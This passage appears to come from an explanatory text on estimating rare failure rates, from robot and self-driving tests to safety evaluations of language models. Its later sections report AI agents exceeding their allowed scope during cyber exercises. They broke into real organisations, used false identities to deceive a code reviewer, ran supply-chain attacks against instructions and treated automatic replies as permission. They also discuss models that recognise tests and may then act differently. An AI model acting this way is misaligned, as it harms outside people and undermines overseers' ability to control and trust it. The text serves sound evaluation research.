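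To estimate the failure rate, the method does the following:

1. Draw a starting condition from p, the deployment distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the policy from the condition kept. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the planned number of tests, and divide the total by that number.
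5. Multiply the result by the average of √f(x) over a large number of fresh draws from p.

Steps 1 and 2 produce cases from the best proposal if the predictor is right. If the predictor is wrong, the weights in steps 3 and 5 still keep the estimate unbiased, as long as the predictor gives every case that can fail a probability above zero. Drawing conditions and running the predictor take little computing time compared with running the policy, so the method can reject many conditions for each one it tests.

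The researchers tested five humanoid policies and five policies that drove a car in a racing simulator. For the humanoid, they could choose the starting pose, and a failure was a fall. For the car, they could choose the shape of the track, and a failure was hitting a wall.

They first used the predictor only to find a failure. They drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. This took 5 episodes for a typical driving policy, compared with about 1,000 in random testing, and 33 for a typical humanoid policy, compared with about 110,000. The median reductions were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Time fell by less because the predictor needed training, but finding a humanoid failure still took about 76 minutes instead of 77 hours.

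Estimating the failure rate was harder. The researchers counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, and recorded how many episodes each method needed to produce a good estimate in 95% of repeated runs.

| Policy | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

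These reductions are much smaller because a search can stop at the first weak spot it finds, whereas an estimate has to cover all of them. Accuracy within a factor of three is also a loose target. If a policy fails once in 110,000 episodes, any estimate from about one in 330,000 to one in 37,000 meets it.

Even a rough estimate can help in choosing between policies. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so it could not rank them. The predictor soon found failures in the weak versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. Taking the last version would not have worked, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

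The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished policy's failures, though not necessarily at the same rate. If an earlier version of the warehouse robot collided ten times as often in every situation, the predictor's values would all be ten times too high, but the proposal and the weights would stay the same. The method can miss a fault that is new in the finished policy. Suppose the last stage of training taught the robot to drive faster, and it now skids on wet floors. The earlier versions never skidded, so the predictor may give wet floors a very low risk, and the test would then hardly include them.

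Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the estimate will then often be too low. They expect a predictor trained on weaker policies to overstate the risk, which is the safer error. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that assigns higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random tests' result if those tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests compared with random testing alone.

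### Traffic that turns adversarial during the episode

The method controls only the starting condition of each episode. A forklift driver may cause a collision by turning suddenly halfway through, and choosing the starting positions well makes this only slightly more likely. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) controlled the surrounding traffic throughout the episode in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*.

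Their test begins with a model of natural traffic, built from a large set of recordings of human driving in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives the probability of every manoeuvre for each vehicle around the tested car. Most of the time, all vehicles follow the model. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car. A separate measure of danger determines the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

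Each step of an episode contributes a ratio, the probability of the traffic's actions in the natural model divided by their probability in the test, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given step, and the test raises this to 1 in 100. If the driver cuts in, that step contributes 0.01. If not, it contributes 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. Steps where the test keeps the natural probabilities contribute exactly 1. Adaptive stress testing uses a similar probability model to rank failures, but here the probabilities are used to estimate a crash rate from a sample of crashes.

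#### Training on critical states only

The network has to learn when to raise the probability and by how much. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this poorly because nearly all its data come from moments when nothing the other vehicles do could cause a crash. Feng and colleagues call such states uncritical and remove them from the training data. They then join the remaining states, so that an episode's result is credited only to decisions that could have affected it. If a forklift is near the warehouse robot for 5 of the 200 steps in an episode, the adversary learns only from those 5 steps.

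They first checked this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and was trained to make it crash. Removing uncritical states discarded 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while an identical network trained on all the steps made no progress.

The goal is a low-variance estimate of the crash rate, so the researchers penalised the network for each crash by an amount that grew with the crash's importance weight. The average penalty then measures the variance of the estimate. Rewarding the network for causing as many crashes as possible would have taught it the wrong behaviour for this goal.

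This reward gives no penalty to an episode without a crash. When the network trained on episodes it had generated itself, it could therefore lower its penalty by no longer producing crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers corrected this by collecting the training episodes with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

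#### Results in simulation

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1 in 300 adversarial episodes (3.21 × 10⁻³), compared with about 1 in 6 million in natural traffic (1.58 × 10⁻⁷). After weighting, the adversarial crash rates were consistent with those in natural traffic, both overall and for each type of crash.

The researchers then compared how many tests each method needed before the margin of error shrank to 30% of the estimated rate. Natural traffic required 190 million tests and adversarial traffic an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The reductions were similar on three-lane roads and at a simulated German roundabout. For 25-kilometre trips, the number of tests fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. Without retraining, the same adversarial traffic also reduced the number of tests for a second driving model by a factor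 of about 1,000.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in adversarial traffic, but the number of tests needed for the same precision fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. At these crash rates, 1.9 × 10⁸ natural episodes contain about 30 crashes, and 9.1 × 10⁴ adversarial episodes contain about 290. A weighted crash therefore provided, on average, only about a tenth as much information as a natural one.

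The check against natural traffic is imprecise because it rests on few crashes. The researchers simulated 234 million natural episodes, but at the measured rate only about 37 of them ended in a crash. The natural crash rate therefore has a margin of error of roughly 30%, and the rates for individual crash types are even less certain. The comparison rules out a large bias but could miss a bias of 10% or 20%.

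#### Tests with a real car

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio. The crash rate estimate reached the 30% margin of error after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Reaching that margin in natural traffic would have taken about 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

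These reductions of more than 100,000 times are much larger than those in simulation, but they apply to an easier problem. The researchers replaced their detailed traffic model with a simplified one for the track tests, because even the roughly 10,000 laps required with the detailed model were too many for a university group. The car also received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests didn't measure crashes caused by its failure to detect them.

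### Unbiased with respect to a model

Feng and colleagues call an estimate "unbiased" if its expected value is the same as that of tests in their simulated natural traffic. The weights correct for the difference between adversarial traffic and the traffic model, but they can't correct for differences between the model and real roads. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be about half the true rate, however many tests the researchers run.

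The researchers argue that their natural traffic can represent real-world safety because they built it from real driving data. This is reasonable for common behaviour, which the recordings cover well, but less certain for the rare manoeuvres that cause most crashes, since even large recordings contain few of them. The model also covers only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, although the researchers say they could add conditions such as weather.

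The warehouse engineers have the same problem with one number, the share of crossings, which they can only estimate from their log as between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With the collision rates from the worked example, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.030% to 0.082%. To narrow this range, the engineers would have to record more ordinary episodes in the warehouse, since more simulated tests would not help. Counting crossings in those episodes is much easier than waiting for collisions.

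### How estimates go wrong

Even with a perfect model of deployment, a weighted estimate can be far from the truth. Three causes are especially common.

#### A missed type of failure

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a controller would fail to balance a pendulum pushed by random forces. The pendulum falls in about 1 in 50,000 episodes, either to the left or to the right. In one version of the task, they trained a single proposal, which tended to find falls in only one direction. Across ten repetitions of 50,000 episodes each, the estimate was 51% too low on average.

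The ten errors also had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so a team that repeated the estimate to check it would have got results that agreed closely but centered on half the true value.

Corso and colleagues then trained two proposals at once, and each came to specialise in one direction. The average error shrank to −4%. To combine the samples, they weighted each one by p(x) divided by the average of the two proposals, so that a fall that either proposal was likely to produce did not get a huge weight.

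Choosing dangerous cases with the wrong surrogate, a model that stands in for the tested policy, can have the same effect. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a driving model in overtaking scenarios built using a more cautious surrogate. The surrogate could handle some situations in which the tested model crashed, so the test rarely included those situations, and the estimate didn't converge to the true crash rate.

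Yang and colleagues tested three driving models using an equal mixture of three surrogates (normal, aggressive and cautious). This gave the right crash rate for all three models with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than natural traffic required. When they adjusted the mixture to each model using early test results, they needed 43 to 46 times fewer tests than with natural traffic.

These reductions are far smaller than the 2,100-fold reduction that Feng and colleagues reported. The scenarios differ, so the figures don't show which method is better, but they suggest that engineers shouldn't expect a reduction that large for every system.

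#### A few huge weights

A proposal can cover a type of failure in theory but draw it so rarely that a test of realistic size almost never includes it. Suppose the robot always crashes when two forklifts approach from opposite sides. If this approach occurs in 1 in 10,000 deployment episodes but only 1 in a million test episodes, each test episode that includes it has a weight of 100.

In a test of 10,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that the situation never comes up, and the estimate then leaves out the 0.01% that the situation contributes to the failure rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, the situation usually comes up once and adds 100/10,000 = 1%, which is 100 times too much. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but it is too low in nearly every one.

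*Defensive importance sampling* limits the weights by drawing some of the cases from the deployment distribution itself. If half of them come from p and half from q, the weight is

p(x) / [½p(x) + ½q(x)],

which can never exceed 2. In the example, the chance that the test includes the two forklifts rises from 1% to about 40%.

Drawing half of the cases at random from ordinary operation also removes the bias from the test that contained only crossings, and random testing would still need about 2.4 times as many tests. But the random half finds unknown types of failure no faster than random testing does. In the pendulum experiment, adding random episodes didn't improve the estimates, probably because falls were so rare that the random episodes contained hardly any.

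#### Long episodes

When the test changes the probabilities at every step, the weight is a product of many ratios, and small differences multiply. Suppose a forklift driver swerves with probability 1% at each step and the test raises this to 10%. The expected square of the ratio for one step is

0.01²/0.1 + 0.99²/0.9 = 1.09.

Over 200 independent steps, the expected square of the weight is 1.09²⁰⁰, or about 30 million. For a failure unrelated to swerving, such as hitting a shelf, the variance of the estimate is about 30 million times as large as in random testing. If the test changes the probability at only five steps, the factor is 1.09⁵, or about 1.5.

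This is why Feng and colleagues let the traffic behave naturally except at critical moments. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the long product in another way. Its adversary can change the environment at every step, but the method learns each state's failure probability from the estimated failure probability of the next state, so each update uses the ratio for only one step. A minimum value in the adversary's update rule keeps that ratio bounded.

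In a small grid world where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, the method needed about 8,900 steps, compared with 78,300 for random testing. However, errors in the estimate for one state can spread to others, as they can with the value functions used to evaluate a policy from a log.

### Checking the weights

Like the weights for a log, these weights should average close to 1 over all tests, including those without a failure, because Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. In the test with only crossings, every weight is 0.01, so the average is also 0.01, which shows that 99% of the robot's operation is missing. But leaving out something that affects few episodes hardly changes the average, as with the swerves missing from the warehouse log.

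The *effective sample size* measures how much information is lost because the weights are unequal. For rare failures, it's most useful to calculate it from the weights of the failed tests alone:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The margin of error, as a share of the estimated failure rate, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size.

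Suppose the engineers run 10,000 tests with the best proposal from the worked example and see 67 collisions at crossings and one in an ordinary episode. The estimate is

(67 × 0.0595 + 1 × 1.19) / 10,000 = 0.052%.

The effective sample size is about 16, so the 68 collisions give about as much information as 16 equally weighted ones. The single ordinary collision accounts for 23% of the estimate. A report should include both figures because they show how much the result depends on one event.

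These checks can also give their best results when the estimate is wrong. In the same example, there is a 44% chance that none of the roughly 8,300 ordinary tests ends in a collision. When that happens, the 67 collisions from the other tests all have the same weight, so the effective sample size rises to 67 and the estimate seems twice as precise. But the estimate itself falls to 0.040%, a fifth below the true rate.

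The engineers can catch this by looking at each group separately. By the rule of three, the collision rate in ordinary episodes could still be as high as 0.036% after 8,300 tests with no collisions, so the total rate could be nearly twice the estimate. This works because the engineers know that ordinary episodes form a group with no observed failures. They can't do the same for a type of failure they haven't thought of, and no calculation on the recorded weights will reveal it.

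The engineers can get better evidence by running the whole method on a weaker version of the policy that fails often enough for random testing to give a good estimate. If the method's estimate disagrees with the one from random testing, the proposal probably misses something. Agreement is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about faults that appeared later in training. For the version they plan to release, the engineers can repeat the estimate with proposals built in different ways, such as from different surrogates. Repeating it with a single proposal would not have exposed the pendulum's missing direction.

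## Realistic tests and stress tests compared

An importance weight corrects for how often a situation appears in a test, but not for a simulated forklift that brakes harder than a real one, or for a system that acts differently because some feature of the test distinguishes it from real use. People call a test "realistic" when it avoids any one of these three problems, even if it still has the other two.

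### Three senses of realism

- *Representative frequencies.* Each situation comes up as often as it does in deployment.
- *Faithful details.* Each situation looks and responds like the real one, including the other drivers, the software tools and the people in it.
- *No signs of a test.* The tested system can't distinguish the test from ordinary use.

The half-and-half warehouse test has faithful details if the simulator is good, but forklift crossings are fifty times as common in it as in the real warehouse. The third sense of realism hardly matters for the robot, because nothing in its training would have taught it to drive more carefully in a simulator. Its policy may drive worse on rendered images than on real ones, but that would be a fault in the simulator's details.

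A language-model agent can read file names, dates and instructions, and these may reveal where it is running. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed an agent in a sealed-off part of its research system. AISI reports that, despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

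A test can have faithful details without the other two kinds of realism. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let the models reach the real internet. The systems they found there were real in every detail, yet one model, Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. The frequencies weren't representative either, since few users order a model to attack a company's network.

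### The case for realistic tests

The argument for realistic tests has three premises:

1. People deciding on a release want to know how often the policy will cause harm in use.
2. Cases drawn at random from real use contain each situation in the right proportion.
3. The policy behaves in the test as it would in use.

If all three hold, the share of test episodes that end in failure estimates the failure rate. Testers don't need importance weights or a theory about where the faults lie.

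Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, built a test of this kind at OpenAI from real ChatGPT conversations:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a grading model to check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools.
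4. Take the share of replies with each kind as a forecast. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

They compared this with a stress set that OpenAI already used, made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the random conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the stress set, which is close to chance. Prompts chosen because older models failed on them presumably reveal little about new faults, much as scenes chosen for one planner's failures were a poor guide to the others.

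However, the simulation had no overall advantage over simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation's forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and no better for the other 9. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was better for 8. This is still useful, because developers don't know in advance which kinds will change.

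#### Objections to the premises

Conversations with an old model may differ from those with a new one, so the second premise is only approximately true. After the release, Williams and colleagues could measure the error from this difference by having GPT-5.4 reply to both sets of conversations. If this had been the only source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

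The worst actual forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. In this fault, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model exploits the way its training rewards it. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that don't respond as they would in use. These details were the weak point, since the frequencies were roughly right.

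The second premise also doesn't specify the size of the sample. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations. By the rule of three, a fault that never occurs in that many independent conversations could still occur in up to 2.3 per million. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could mean up to 230 cases daily. This may be tolerable if the fault is a rude reply, but not if it is help with a serious crime.

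The third premise, that the system follows the same policy or nearly the same one in testing and in deployment, may not hold for language models. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption. Without it, a clean test result could come from a policy that is always safe or from one that is safe only in tests. Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that signs of the model recognising a test were about as common in the replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far more common in traditional safety tests.

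### The case for stress tests

The argument for stress tests starts from the harms that a random sample would miss:

1. Some harms are severe enough to matter even if they are very rare.
2. A realistic test of affordable size will probably contain none of the situations that lead to them.
3. What a policy does in a constructed version of such a situation is evidence of what it would do in a real one.

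Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. An objection to the second is that a developer can observe millions of real episodes at little cost once its product is in use. But each failure observed this way has already happened to somebody. Waiting for this evidence is reasonable for frequent, mild faults but hard to defend for a collision that could kill a warehouse worker.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because a constructed situation may differ from the real one in ways that change what the policy does. However, some of the behaviour seen in stress tests has also occurred outside them. In July 2026, agents in an AISI exercise deceived real people on the live internet, so this kind of deception isn't limited to tests with simulated people. Such cases show that a behaviour is possible, but not that it is equally frequent in both settings.

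Another objection is that people construct only the situations they think of. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Random testing and adversarial search can find some of the situations that people miss.

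### Stress results that are too high

A policy may fail often in a stress test but hardly ever in use because the dangerous situation is rare. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the test results if they know how rare the situation is, but high failure rates in stress tests also have other causes.

One of these causes is a tester that adapts. Anthropic simulated the situation from its most serious incident, using another model to play the environment and try to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic expects that a fixed scenario would give lower rates. It doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions, which the scenario relied on, occur in real use.

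AISI's July exercise provides a rough comparison for Mythos 5, since the agents could reach real systems and no auditor was trying to provoke them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The two tests used different tasks and definitions of harm, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 21% and 82% is due to the auditor.

Leaving defences out of a test can also raise the success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to take control of a simulated company network. AISI built the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

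The network had automated protection but no security staff. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, during which a real security team might have noticed and responded. The network also had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). But all the runs used the same network, so they provide only one observation for estimating how the model would do against other companies.

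### Stress results that are too low

Limited testing effort can make a system look safer or less capable than it is. Testers usually cap how much computing an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising these caps changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An attacker with more money or patience than the testers can exceed these caps.

The score also falls when developers train a policy on the stress set itself or on close copies of it. Suppose the warehouse engineers have a set of crossings that covers 40% of the kinds that occur in the building, and their policy collides in 20% of crossings of every kind. They retrain it on the set, and it now collides in only 2% of those crossings. If nothing carries over to the other kinds, the collision rate over all crossings is

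0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%.

The retraining did make the robot safer, because 12.8% is better than 20%, but reporting 2% would be a mistake. Similarly, retraining KataGo stopped the original attack completely but not a variant of it.

Developers of language models face this problem whenever they respond to an incident. Anthropic has made simulations of past incidents a standard part of its tests before release, which should detect the same faults if they return. But once developers know a scenario, they may deliberately train the model to pass it or favour changes that improve its score. A good score is then weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

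A reader therefore needs to know whether the training or the test came first. OpenAI added this information to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The revised card identifies which tests of the model's behaviour OpenAI built after training. It also explains how a *honeypot* test, which tempts the model to misbehave, relates to the training and to an earlier incident. The revision adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

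To keep a stress set informative, the engineers should hold out whole kinds of danger, as they would whole buildings or tasks.

### Systems that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to pick up signs that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises the test in a share a of episodes, fails in a fraction f_r of those and fails in a fraction f_u of the rest. The measured failure rate is

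a × f_r + (1 − a) × f_u.

If the same situations never look like a test in deployment, the true rate is f_u. Suppose f_u is 1% and f_r is 0.1%, because the system behaves better when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the test episodes as tests, the measured rate is 0.82%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the true rate.

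Discarding the episodes in which the system recognised the test is an unreliable correction because recognition is hard to detect. It could also leave unusually mild scenarios, since the most dangerous ones may be the easiest to recognise.

#### What a model writes and what it represents

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared this measure with signals inside six openly available models. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was addressed to a model talking to a real user and the other to a model talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activity between the paired prompts to get a direction in the model's internal state, then used it to classify new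 prompts.

This direction separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. Across prompts, the internal signal was almost unrelated to written remarks about being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model.

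The internal signal may partly reflect topic or style, because real conversations differ from test questions in many ways. But it has some influence on what models write. In the models tested, shifting the internal state towards the "evaluator" side raised the average score for written awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Developers should therefore treat many written remarks as a sign that a test is contrived, but shouldn't treat their absence as evidence that the model failed to recognise the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, takes this approach. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because such remarks were too common for the results to be reliable.

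#### How recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can measure the effect by changing the signs and keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model trained to output a certain marker when it recognises a test. Adding a note that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and a note that it was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. A note that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Telling a model that it is deployed may therefore not remove the problem.

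Recognizing a test doesn't always make a system behave better. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where its reasoning described something as fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted the computers as real but thought the people were bots or actors. With the numbers used above, if recognition raised the failure rate to 3% and occurred in 90% of episodes, the test would measure a failure rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate.

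The evidence from Mythos 5 suggests that such models can also do harm when something is at stake. Anthropic replayed parts of the real incident with stronger signs that the environment was real, and the model mostly acted as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single pieces of the same evidence were much more likely to read them as real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It now regrets that its first account treated the model's statements about a simulation as what the model believed.

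Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Anthropic replayed the run with various changes and recorded how often the model acted against the company.

| Change to the record | Runs with any action against the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
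| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Permission affected this model's results much more than realism did. One sentence in the instructions changed the result completely, whereas even the greatest effort to hide the simulation would have changed little.

Why systems recognise tests is also uncertain. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, seemed to detect signs of a test better. Shifting one model's internal state towards sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as shifting it towards scheming. Increased awareness alone is therefore weak evidence that a model intends to deceive its testers.

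### When a test harms people outside it

Connecting a test to the internet is the most faithful way to reproduce online conditions. AISI did this in its July 2026 exercise so that agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. It also switched off the models' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

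Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the reviewer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

The exercise's design contributed to the problem. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some that were off limits, but OpenAI notes that they didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, an error also made the task appear impossible within its limits. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the error explains only part of what happened. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July through general security monitoring, because the exercise had no monitoring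 of its own.

Nobody had chosen the extra realism in Anthropic's case. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations it could initially reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, and with it a fourth incident, in records its first scan had missed. A much wider search then found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the events as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but in a later assessment it also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness.

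AISI ran its next test of this behaviour entirely in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. These attacks were more complete than those in July, and the simulation kept them away from live systems. However, it also contained signs that it was a simulation, which might have changed the models' behaviour. AISI calls this the main limitation of the results.

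Testers can keep some of the realism without the danger. Feng and colleagues put a real car on a test track among simulated vehicles. Williams and colleagues used real conversations but didn't send the new model's replies to users. AISI now plans to restrict which parts of the internet an agent can reach and to monitor each exercise as it runs. Its position is that testers must justify open access.

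Simulations can have setup errors too. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a mistake in AISI's company-network test gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI ran the test with the internet off, so nobody outside was at risk, but the mistake changed what the test measured because the models started with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first.

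### What a rate of 29.2% predicts

The rate describes one model in one simulated exercise without its usual filters. To predict how often such attacks would happen in use, somebody would have to multiply three numbers:

(how often a similar situation arises) × (how often the model then attacks) × (how often the safeguards fail to stop it).

AISI measured something close to the second. If similar situations arise in 1 of 100,000 tasks, the 29.2% rate carries over unchanged, and the safeguards stop 95% of the attacks, about 1 attack gets through per 7 million tasks. If the situations arise in 1 of 1,000 tasks and the safeguards stop half the attacks, about 1 gets through per 6,800 tasks. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and they account for the entire thousandfold difference, since both calculations use the same measured rate.

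The comparison between models is more reliable because they all faced the same exercise. But Astra may not be 4.6 times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol in use. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. If a person had been there to refuse, Astra's rate might have fallen a lot, while GPT-5.6 Sol's might have stayed the same because it never requested permission.

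Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much better at hacking. But AISI found that it engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another simulation, Anthropic separated willingness from skill by making the attack easy. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a model it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The trained model's attacks also show that the test could detect the fault, which is the purpose of planting a fault in a copy of the warehouse policy.

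The 29.2% figure does show that GPT-6 Astra could, and sometimes did, carry out such an attack without being asked. Some attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems. These results are a good reason to keep safeguards in place, however often such attacks turn out to happen in real use.

### Which test answers which decision

| Decision | Most useful test | Result to look at |
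|---|---|---|
| Which version is better for users | The same realistic cases for every version | Difference in failure rate or cost |
| How much harm to expect | A realistic sample, plus weighted cases for rare dangers | Failures per episode, multiplied by their cost |
| What to repair | Stress tests and adversarial search | Each confirmed failure |
| Whether to release | All of the above, with the safeguards both on and off | Upper limits on harm and a list of unrepaired severe faults |

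The choice of test can change which policy ranks higher, as it did for the two retrained warehouse policies. OpenAI reports that across its own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In AISI's simulation, the order was reversed. Both results can be correct if Astra breaks fewer rules in most situations but goes further in a few extreme ones. A customer choosing an office assistant would weigh the first result more heavily, while someone planning to give an agent broad network access should look closely at the second.

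A single verified success can be enough to reveal a fault or show that a capability exists. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its threshold for critical cyber capability after the model had, among other things, built complete attacks on well-protected software. The model's success rate still matters for estimating the cost of an attack.

A release decision needs tests with the safeguards off, which show what would happen if they failed, and tests with them on, which show what users will encounter. Neither kind of test rules out faults that appear only in long, varied use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Claude model emerged only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. It argues that control should rely mainly on staged release and live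 monitoring.

Staged release is also a test on real people, so it needs the same precautions as AISI's exercise. The warehouse company could start with one robot at half speed on the quiet shift. It would use the realistic tests to estimate how many collisions to expect and the stress tests to decide which situations to watch for. If the robot then had a kind of collision that the company hadn't predicted from either set of tests, the company would find out before installing fifty robots.

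### What a report must state

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it, and C is the context of use. Its example is a medical assistant that answers a question about drug interactions at once in one product and first asks about allergies in another, although both products use the same model. A score for the model can't distinguish them. A reader therefore needs at least the following information:

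- *The system.* This includes the version, the instructions, the tools and which safeguards were on.
- *The cases.* The report should state where they came from, how common they are in use, and whether anybody chose them for a policy's past failures.
- *The failure and the denominator.* Anthropic's first six runs out of 141,006 are not a failure rate for exercises with accidental internet access, because the 141,006 are all the runs in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did.
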